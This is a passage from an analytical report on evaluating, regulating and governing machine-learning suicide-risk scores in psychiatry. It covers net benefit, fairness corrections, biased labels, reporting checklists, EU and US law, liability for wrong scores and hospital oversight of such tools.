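Suppose 1,000 patients will attempt suicide, a model flags 45% of them, half of the flags lead to extra care, and that care prevents one attempt in ten. The programme prevents about 22 attempts. A better model with 60% sensitivity would raise that to 30, while keeping the old model and getting staff to act on 90% of its flags would raise it to about 40. If the care doesn't work, the programme prevents no attempts, however accurate the model is. Low follow-up and ineffective care both occur in practice. Clinicians in the Vanderbilt trial documented an assessment after only a minority of alerts, and in another large trial,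 outreach to people with suicidal thoughts did not reduce self-harm.

False alarms also have a cost, which researchers can include with a measure called net benefit. For a given number of patients or visits, it is

net benefit = correct flags − false flags × *t* / (1 − *t*)

where *t* is the lowest risk at which a clinician would think the response worthwhile. The model in this report's first worked example made 40 correct and 4,995 false flags in 100,000 visits. If a clinic would make 199 needless phone calls to reach one person who would otherwise attempt suicide, *t* is 0.5% and the net benefit is about 15, equivalent to 15 correct flags with no false alarms. If it would make only 99 needless calls, the net benefit is about −10, and the clinic would do better to call nobody. For a hospital admission, a clinician might accept at most four needless cases for each needed one. The net benefit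 is then about −1,209.

Coutts and colleagues found a net benefit for their remission models when *t* was between 50% and 90%. The measure depends on the assumption that acting on a correct prediction helps the patient, and only a study of real care can establish that it does.

Testing should start with silent running, in which the model scores live records but no one sees the scores, because a model that works on old records can fail on live ones. For example, if a clinic enters a diagnosis code a week after the visit, the code is in the historical data but not yet in the live record when the model has to score it. Silent running would expose this problem and let the hospital see how many alerts to expect.

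A randomised trial then has to test the score and the response together. Researchers can score everyone, show the flags to clinicians in a random half of clinics, and compare the high-scoring patients in both halves. They should count involuntary admissions as well as suicide attempts. Such trials have to be large. If 5% of flagged patients would attempt suicide without the programme, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 57,000 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a one-tenth reduction in attempts, or about 4,500 for the same chance of detecting a one-third reduction. Randomising whole clinics usually requires more patients.

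### Watching the model after launch

Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model", because a good test result applies only to the patients and period tested. A health system should therefore keep checking the number of flags, the share of missing data, the calibration of the scores and the errors in each group after launch.

These checks are harder to interpret once staff act on the scores, because prevented attempts look like false alarms. Nobody was using the models that Walker and colleagues re-tested, so staff action cannot explain the overestimates at the top of the scale. Once a model is in use, a health system could mistake successful care for drift, lower the scores and withdraw help that was working. Comparing results with clinics that do not yet receive the flags would guard against this.

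### Changing the data, the fitting or the threshold

If testing shows that a model fails one group, the most direct remedy is to improve the labels, for example by having reviewers search clinical notes for self-harm that was never coded. This takes skilled reviewers a lot of time. Once the developer corrects the test labels too, the model may look less accurate, because uncoded cases that it failed to flag now count as errors.

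Reweighing makes some patients count more than others during training, without changing their labels. In a hypothetical hospital, 700 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men received a sedative. That is 60% of all patients, so 600 in each group would have received it if gender made no difference. Each patient's weight is the expected number of patients with the same gender and treatment status, divided by the actual number.

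| Patients | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who received the drug | 700 | 600 | 0.86 |
| Women who did not | 300 | 400 | 1.33 |
| Men who received the drug | 500 | 600 | 1.20 |
| Men who did not | 500 | 400 | 0.80 |

In the weighted data, gender no longer predicts who gets the drug, so the model is less likely to use gender or variables that stand in for it.

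Mosteiro, Kuiper and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Discovery in Machine Learning Models for Mental Health*, tried this at a psychiatric department in Utrecht. Their model used data from the first 14 days of 3,192 admissions to predict whether staff would give a patient benzodiazepines, which are addictive sedatives, during the rest of the stay. A hospital might use it to find patients at risk of taking the drugs for too long. The researchers measured disparate impact, here the rate of favourable predictions for women divided by the rate for men, so 1 means the rates are equal.

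They also tested a fairness constraint, which changes the fitting procedure instead of the data. Ordinary fitting minimises prediction error. With a constraint, the computer minimises

prediction error + penalty weight × measure of unfairness

so it accepts somewhat worse predictions in exchange for a smaller difference between groups.

| Utrecht regression model | Disparate impact | Balanced accuracy |
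|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.793 | 0.834 |
| Reweighing | 0.869 | 0.830 |
| Fairness penalty | 0.886 | 0.793 |

Reweighing achieved most of the improvement with almost no loss of accuracy. The penalty reduced balanced accuracy by four percentage points and added little further improvement. But Mosteiro and colleagues don't specify whether the favourable prediction is getting the drug or avoiding it, so the ratio shows that the model treated men and women differently but not which group was worse off. Because the drug relieves anxiety but causes dependence, either getting it or going without it could be harmful.

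A fairness constraint reduced performance less in a much larger English study. Shipman and Ushakova (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning for Predicting Recovery and Dropout in NHS Talking Therapies*, used the records of 33,341 patients of a public psychological therapy service. Their ordinary models had AUCs of 0.65 for dropout after assessment and 0.75 for recovery. Sensitivity differed by more than 40 percentage points between age groups and more than 30 between ethnic groups. They then added a penalty that adjusted automatically during training to narrow these gaps.

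With the penalty, the AUCs were between 0.64 and 0.74, and the gaps shrank by up to 84% for age, about 50% for gender and 40% for ethnicity. This is a worthwhile trade-off if it holds up elsewhere, but a 40% cut in a 30-point gap still leaves 18 points. The published summary gives no sensitivities for individual groups, which matters because, as in the study of children's notes, a gap can narrow because the model gets worse for the group it used to serve best.

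The last option is to set a different threshold for each group without changing the model. This takes little computation and can equalise sensitivity exactly in the data used to set the thresholds. But staff then treat two patients with the same score differently, the system needs a record of each patient's group, and the group with the lower threshold gets more false alarms.

The developer also needs separate data to choose the thresholds. Mosteiro and colleagues did not test this type of correction because they expect clinics, which have small datasets, to need all their data to build the model. If a group has twelve attempts, a threshold meant to catch half of them depends on a single patient's score.

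### Why none of these methods repairs a biased label

Reweighing, constraints and group thresholds all treat the recorded outcome as the truth. In the earlier example of uneven recording, two groups each contained 1,000 people who harmed themselves, but staff recorded 600 cases in the first group and 300 in the second. Suppose a developer adjusts a model until it catches half of the recorded cases in each group. Suppose also that it catches only a fifth of the unrecorded cases, because these often look different in the data.

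| Cases caught | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 300 of 600 | 150 of 300 |
| Unrecorded | 80 of 400 | 140 of 700 |
| All | 380 of 1,000 (38%) | 290 of 1,000 (29%) |

An auditor using the records would find equal sensitivities of 50%, although the model misses many more people in the second group.

Reweighing would train the model as if both groups had the same rate of self-harm, which they do in this example. If people in the second group really harmed themselves half as often, the same weights would erase a true difference and divert help from people at higher risk. The records would look identical in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as patient interviews, could show which is true.

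The Utrecht label has a similar weakness, because it records who received benzodiazepines rather than who needed them. If staff had given them too readily to one sex, equalising the predictions would not show which patients should have been treated differently. In the NHS study, some patients may drop out because the service offers no evening appointments or no interpreter. Constraining the model to predict dropout more evenly across groups would not remove those barriers.

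### What the checklists require

Readers can find these problems only if researchers report them. TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist of what a study of a prediction model should report, whether the model is a regression or a neural network. It replaced a 2015 version written mainly for regression, and it covers fairness, open science and patient involvement. For later stages of testing, DECIDE-AI covers early use in live care, SPIRIT-AI covers trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI covers trial results.

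TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline, so a study can satisfy every item and still describe a bad model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for judging a model's quality and risk of bias. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the tool. The questions cover the patients and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis, and a single "no" is enough to raise a concern.

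*Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* explains that reviewers also check whether each predictor would be available when clinicians use the model, and whether information could have leaked from the test data into training. The first check could catch a diagnosis code that arrives a week late, and the second could catch data split by visit rather than by patient. A reviewer can also question how researchers defined and measured the outcome, but cannot tell from the researchers' paper alone how many cases staff failed to record.

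Research on language models falls well short of these standards. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, Bleuze, Fort and colleagues (2026) reviewed 201 studies published from 2019 to 2024 that used such models to detect mental health conditions from text. Two-thirds used posts from social media and online forums, and only ten used health records. In one popular dataset, Reddit users count as depressed if they wrote that they had been diagnosed, while the comparison group includes people who posted in a depression forum without mentioning a diagnosis.

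| What the 201 studies reported | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Any theme related to bias or clinical usefulness | 164 (82%) |
| How many people the data came from | 79 (39%) |
| A standard psychiatric questionnaire or classification behind the labels | 64 (32%) |
| Any demographic information about those people | 43 (21%) |
| Labels from trained clinicians | 17 (8%) |
| Any discussion of fairness between groups | 5 (2%) |

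Most researchers mentioned bias or usefulness, but very few gave readers the information to assess either. Bleuze and colleagues found no systematic test of these systems in a realistic clinical setting and knew of none in routine care. Their search ended in 2024, and most of the studies used BERT, a small language model from 2018, or related models. Newer models process clinical text far better, but a more capable model trained on the same Reddit labels would still learn to predict who announces a diagnosis online.

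## Who sets the rules, and who answers for a harmful decision?

Reporting checklists such as TRIPOD+AI are voluntary, so the law determines what testing is compulsory. As of December 2026, the European Union has postponed its main duties for medical AI until 2028, and the United States is about to drop the federal rule requiring software companies to disclose how their predictive tools work.

To compare the rules, suppose a company sells hospitals a score that estimates each adult outpatient's risk of a suicide attempt in the next 90 days. The formula uses coded diagnoses, prescriptions, past admissions, age and sex. Case managers phone the patients in the top 5%, and emergency physicians can see the score when they decide whether to admit someone.

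### The score in a European hospital

Medical device law already covers this score. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, a viewpoint by Madeira, Águas and colleagues (October 2026), explains that the EU's Medical Device Regulation clearly applies to some psychiatric software, including software intended to predict relapse or recommend treatment. The company needs a clinical evaluation, a conformity assessment (a check that the product meets the regulation's requirements) and a plan for monitoring the score after sale. It generally does not need a randomised trial showing that patients do better.

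The EU's AI Act adds further duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess under device law. The company will have to manage risks, check that its training data are representative, keep technical records and logs, tell the hospital about the score's limits and design it so that people can oversee it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these duties. They now start on 2 August 2028 for medical devices, a year later than planned, and on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage of patients. Madeira and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the main starting date, which no longer applies to these duties.

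One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are not ready. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only given itself more time.

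The exemption for older systems may matter more to patients than the delay. If the company starts selling its score before August 2028, it will face the high-risk duties only after a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so much may depend on whether a public hospital counts as a public authority. A private hospital could use the old score indefinitely. The exemption also gives the company a reason not to improve an ageing formula, because a major update would trigger the new duties.

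The same amendment allows hospitals that use high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without data on ethnicity, a hospital cannot compare a score's errors between ethnic groups.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also gives patients the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. In the SCHUFA case in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The right might therefore apply here, even though a case manager or physician always acts on the score. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) examines what the ruling could mean for medicine.

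If emergency physicians admitted nearly everyone above a certain score, a patient could use the ruling to argue that the score had made the decision. The argument would be weaker if physicians weighed the score against other evidence. The ruling also might not cover a phone call prompted by a score, because the call might not affect the patient significantly enough. Other rights add little protection. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but van Kolfschooten points out that it excludes decisions made with medical devices. Patients who refuse an automated decision are also not guaranteed one made without AI.

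### The same score in the United States

In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria come from the statute, and software must meet all of them:

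- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It gives health professionals recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or supports such recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it.

The invented score meets the first two criteria, but the third is harder to judge. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific condition as a reason to regulate the software as a device. The new version is more permissive. According to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from established data, such as blood pressure and smoking history, can now avoid device regulation, but software that predicts an imminent event cannot.

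A suicide attempt within 90 days falls somewhere between the two. The company could argue that its score only helps case managers plan their calls, but that argument is weaker when an emergency physician uses the same score to decide whether to admit a patient that night. A forecast for the next 24 hours, like PRIME's, would be even harder to exempt.

Readable models are more likely to meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician can check how they reach a score. But the software only has to be intended to allow this check, and a busy physician may never open the list of inputs.

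If the score is exempt, the company can sell it without showing the FDA any evidence that it works. The government can withdraw an exemption if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but only after giving notice and inviting comments.

Until now, a separate rule has given hospitals some of the missing information. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool the software offers, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and what its known risks are. Developers have also had to manage those risks.

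ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule from the federal office for health information technology, removes these requirements. The office published it on 28 October 2026. Most of it takes effect on 27 December, and some amendments follow on 1 January 2027. In early December, a record company that supplies the invented score therefore still formally has to disclose the 31 facts, but it will no longer have to by early January.

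The government justifies the change as a way to cut costs. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports the projected savings from the whole rule, which also removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. A large hospital chain probably has enough bargaining power to get them, but a small clinic may have to accept what the company offers.

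Hospitals that receive federal money have their own duties under a rule against discrimination, which the Department of Health and Human Services adopted in 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. They had until 1 May 2025 to comply with its requirements for patient care decision tools. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

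The invented score uses age and sex, so it falls under these duties even though it leaves out race. The hospital does not have to show that the score is equally sensitive in every group, and the phrase "reasonable efforts" leaves much open to dispute. A score that used postcodes and insurance type but none of the listed traits could still disadvantage Black patients. It would not trigger the specific duties, but the rule's general ban on discrimination would apply.

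### Does England's advice cover machine learning?

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for the health service. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, it tells staff not to use risk assessment tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. It also tells them not to sort people into low, medium and high risk. Instead, it advises staff to assess each person's needs and work out with that person how to stay safe.

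NICE's reasons were that the tools predict poorly and that a low score can keep someone from getting the care they need. Its evidence came mostly from questionnaires and checklists, but Spittal and colleagues reviewed machine-learning models and judged them too inaccurate for these uses as well. Their review largely answers the objection a developer could raise, that NICE's evidence does not apply to a model trained on millions of records.

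As in Ben's case, the worry about patients losing care hardly applies if every patient gets a proper assessment and the score only adds a phone call. But NICE's advice on prediction makes no exception for this use, so a service that tried it would go against that advice, though not against the reasoning about care.

The guideline covers people who have harmed themselves. Its point about accuracy is even stronger for the invented score, which covers all adult outpatients, because suicide is rarer in that wider group. A calibrated probability, such as the recalibrated Oxford estimate, avoids crude risk bands but is still a prediction.

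NICE guidelines are not law, and clinicians may depart from them for good reason. But a hospital that used the score to discharge people after self-harm would have to explain to a coroner or a court why it had ignored national advice.

### What falls through the gaps

The largest gap in the rules is for software that hospitals build for themselves. EU device law exempts such software from most requirements if the hospital satisfies conditions such as showing that no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. Because no outside body then assesses the software, it may also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. The American disclosure rule applied to companies with certified software, so it never obliged a hospital to describe its own model. Several of the best-known suicide models began inside health systems, so such software is not rare.

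Regulators look mainly at the use the company intends, which creates a second difficulty. If the company sells the score for planning phone calls and the hospital then displays it in the emergency department, the evidence supporting the score no longer matches the decision it informs. None of these rules sets a minimum positive predictive value for admitting someone because a score flagged them. Mental health law limits when a doctor may detain a patient, but it does not specify how much weight the doctor may give a score.

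### If the physician follows a wrong score

A man arrives at the emergency department after an overdose. His two earlier suicide attempts are recorded only in free-text notes, which the model doesn't use, so his risk score is 0.4%. The physician sends him home, and he dies by suicide the next day.

Neither the AI Act nor device law entitles his family to compensation. They can sue for negligence under national law or claim against the company under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, the family has to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

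Even so, a missed case does not prove a defect. If the company accurately disclosed that its score misses half of all attempts, the man's low score may be the kind of error it warned about. The claim would be stronger if the company had trained the model only on coded attempts and had not told the hospital how many attempts go uncoded.

Madeira and colleagues compare four ways to assign responsibility. Applied to this case, they would work as follows.

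| Approach | Who answers for the man's death | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | The physician is partly protected if trusting the score was reasonable | Encourages deference to scores |
| Deviance | The physician, because the score is only a tool | Lets the company and hospital avoid the cost of flaws they control |
| No-fault | An insurance scheme or fund pays his family | Gives everyone less reason to prevent the next error |
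| Layered | Company, hospital and physician, each for what they controlled | The court has to separate three sets of mistakes |

They prefer the layered approach, and this case shows why. The company chose the labels, the hospital decided whether to test the score on its own patients, and the physician could have read the notes and asked about earlier attempts. The physician should also have given far more weight to an overdose that same evening than to a score of 0.4%.

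The proposal is less convincing as a way to compensate the family. If good care prevents only one suicide attempt in ten, the man would probably have died even if everyone had done their job. A court that asks whether the mistake more likely than not caused the death could therefore reject the negligence claim, and nobody would have to pay even if responsibility were shared three ways. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have made causation easier to prove in such cases, but in 2025 it listed the directive for withdrawal because agreement was unlikely.

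### If the physician overrides a right one

Now suppose a woman's score puts her risk of attempting suicide within 90 days at 5%. She has a good explanation for the flag, a safe place to stay and an appointment on Monday, so a psychiatrist lets her go home. Two weeks later she attempts suicide. The flag was correct, but the psychiatrist was not necessarily wrong to discharge her, since 19 in 20 patients with that score will not attempt suicide in that period.

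Psychiatrists who often send at-risk patients home will eventually have a bad outcome, however careful they are. If a psychiatrist sends home 20 patients who each have a 5% risk of attempting suicide, the chance that at least one of them does so is 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

Madeira and colleagues argue, surely rightly, that a clinician can meet the professional standard while overriding an approved tool if the tool's output does not fit the patient or the setting. A court should ask whether the decision was reasonable when the clinician made it, and a short note of the clinician's reasons would help show that it was.

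The opposite mistake, detaining someone because of a false alarm, is less likely to reach a court, so fear of blame pushes clinicians towards admission. Madeira and colleagues cite an Italian survey of 254 psychiatrists in which most respondents said they practised defensively. This was more common among younger and less experienced psychiatrists, and a past complaint was not the main factor. The survey covered only Italy and had no questions about algorithms, but a visible score would give a worried clinician one more reason to admit.

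Under Italy's 2025 law on AI, humans remain responsible for clinical decisions. This stops a hospital from treating a machine as the decision-maker, but it may leave a psychiatrist to answer for a flawed score that the hospital required her to use.

Madeira and colleagues propose a standard of "justified integration", which is not an existing legal rule. Clinicians would need to know what a score is for, consider whether the patient resembles the people it was built on, check it against the rest of the assessment and, in high-stakes decisions, write down why they followed or overrode it. The proposal recommends short templates and protected time to keep the paperwork manageable. Most of this is good practice, but a psychiatrist can judge whether a patient resembles the training population only if the company has described that population. The American rule that required such a description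 is about to end.

### Is a human in charge really making the decision?

Both the AI Act and the FDA's criteria rely on a person who can disagree with the software. Madeira and colleagues claim that formal oversight does not guarantee independent judgement, because clinicians who are formally responsible for a decision can still defer to the score. They admit that there is little direct evidence from psychiatry.

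One study they cite gives the claim only weak support. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people deferred no more to an algorithm's prediction than to a human expert's. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives better support, because clinicians were free to reject a biased model's diagnoses but still became less accurate. Oversight can also fail because nobody looks at the score, as happened with the passive icon at Vanderbilt. There is therefore good evidence for a modest form of the claim, that giving someone the power to overrule a score does not show that they use it well. How often psychiatrists defer to suicide scores remains unknown.

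A hospital could check whether the flag influences admissions by comparing patients just above the threshold with patients just below it. Their estimated risks are almost identical, so physicians who weigh the whole case should admit about the same share of each group. If they admit 10% of the patients just below the threshold and 25% of those just above it, the flag has changed about 15 decisions in every 100 for patients just above the threshold.

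Such a jump would not prove that physicians obey the flag blindly, because the flag might prompt them to ask more questions, and some patients might then reveal a plan to kill themselves. Reviewers would have to read the notes from the extra admissions. If many of the notes give no reason except the score, physicians are providing little real oversight.

### Running a score inside a hospital

Madeira and colleagues make hospitals responsible for purchasing, local testing, training and monitoring, but these duties have little effect unless the hospital assigns them to particular people.

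One person should be responsible for the score, preferably a senior clinician with time set aside for the job. That person should keep a short record of the version in use, the threshold, the permitted uses and the date of the last audit. If nobody is responsible, the data team and the psychiatrists may each assume that the other is checking the score.

An approval committee should decide whether the score goes into use, approving each use separately. It might allow staff to use the score to decide which outpatients to phone, but not allow the score to be displayed in the emergency department. The committee needs a psychiatrist, a nurse, a statistician, a lawyer and someone who has experienced involuntary admission, because that person may notice harms the others would miss. Whoever championed the purchase should not have the deciding vote. Small services could share this expertise across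 a region.

Staff also need to know which incidents to report. These include any suicide attempt by a patient with a low score, but also any admission, restraint or police visit for which the notes list the score as a reason. Many hospital reporting systems are designed around injuries and errors, so a needless but uneventful admission may never appear in them.

Before launch, the committee should set audit dates and decide what results would trigger action. Suppose the score flags 2,000 patients a quarter and predicts that 5% of them will attempt suicide. If the prediction is accurate, the hospital should expect about 100 attempts, though chance could produce anything from about 80 to 120. A count of 150 or 60 would therefore call for an investigation, although 60 might mean that the phone calls are working. For a group with only 100 flagged patients, the expected count is 5 and the plausible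 range is 1 to 9, so the hospital would need to combine several years of data or pool its data with other hospitals'.

Finally, someone on duty must have the power to switch the score off. If a software update on a Friday night deletes the prescription data, scores could fall across the hospital and the flags could stop, and staff might think it was just a quiet weekend. The person on call should be able to replace every score with a message that scores are unavailable, and staff should already know how to assess patients without them.

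### Can an ethical framework fill the gaps?

*Ethical decision-making for AI in mental health* (2025), by Putica, Khanna and colleagues, presents the most detailed framework written specifically for this field, the Integrated Ethical Approach for Computational Psychiatry. The framework draws on 83 studies and has five stages: identification, analysis, decision-making, implementation and review. Each stage has three processes, such as training staff or listing everyone a tool affects. Six values guide every stage: beneficence, autonomy, justice, privacy, transparency and scientific integrity.

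For the invented score, the hospital would first list the people affected, including emergency staff, families and patients with varying capacity to make decisions. It would then test accuracy across groups and check the legal requirements. Clinicians, ethicists and people with lived experience would agree on a threshold and on how to respond to a flag. After launch, the hospital would measure the results and revise the plan. In one of Putica and colleagues' examples, a model detects early warning signs well, but staff respond slowly to alerts at night. An audit of the model's accuracy alone would miss this problem, and the remedy is to reorganise the night shift.

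The framework does not rank its values. Putica and colleagues accept that early help for a suicidal patient can conflict with her right to refuse it, and they want the people involved to negotiate a compromise in each case. This suits psychiatry, where a fixed ranking would often lead to the wrong decision. But two hospitals could complete all 15 processes and still reach opposite decisions about showing the score to emergency physicians. The framework can reveal that a hospital never considered a problem, but not whether the hospital's answer was right.

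The framework also relies on LIME and SHAP to explain models that nobody can interpret, although these explanations can mislead a clinician about an individual patient. Putica and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the framework in practice, but they argue that similar frameworks have become widely used on the basis of their theory. The popularity of such frameworks with hospitals and companies is not evidence that they help patients.

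Morgado (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, calls the framework useful but objects that adoption is voluntary and there is no enforcement. The objection is fair, especially since careless hospitals, which need the framework most, are unlikely to adopt its 15 processes voluntarily. Madeira and colleagues use the framework to support their own proposal, but they do not treat it as a source of legal duties either.

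However, voluntary standards can become binding without a new law. Germany's statutory health insurers pay for certain digital health applications only if the makers show a positive effect on care, which gives companies a financial reason to collect evidence. A hospital could similarly withhold part of the purchase price until the company completes a local test and a subgroup audit. Because the whole framework is untested, enforcing a few checks like these, with results an outsider can verify, makes more sense than requiring a signed form for every process.
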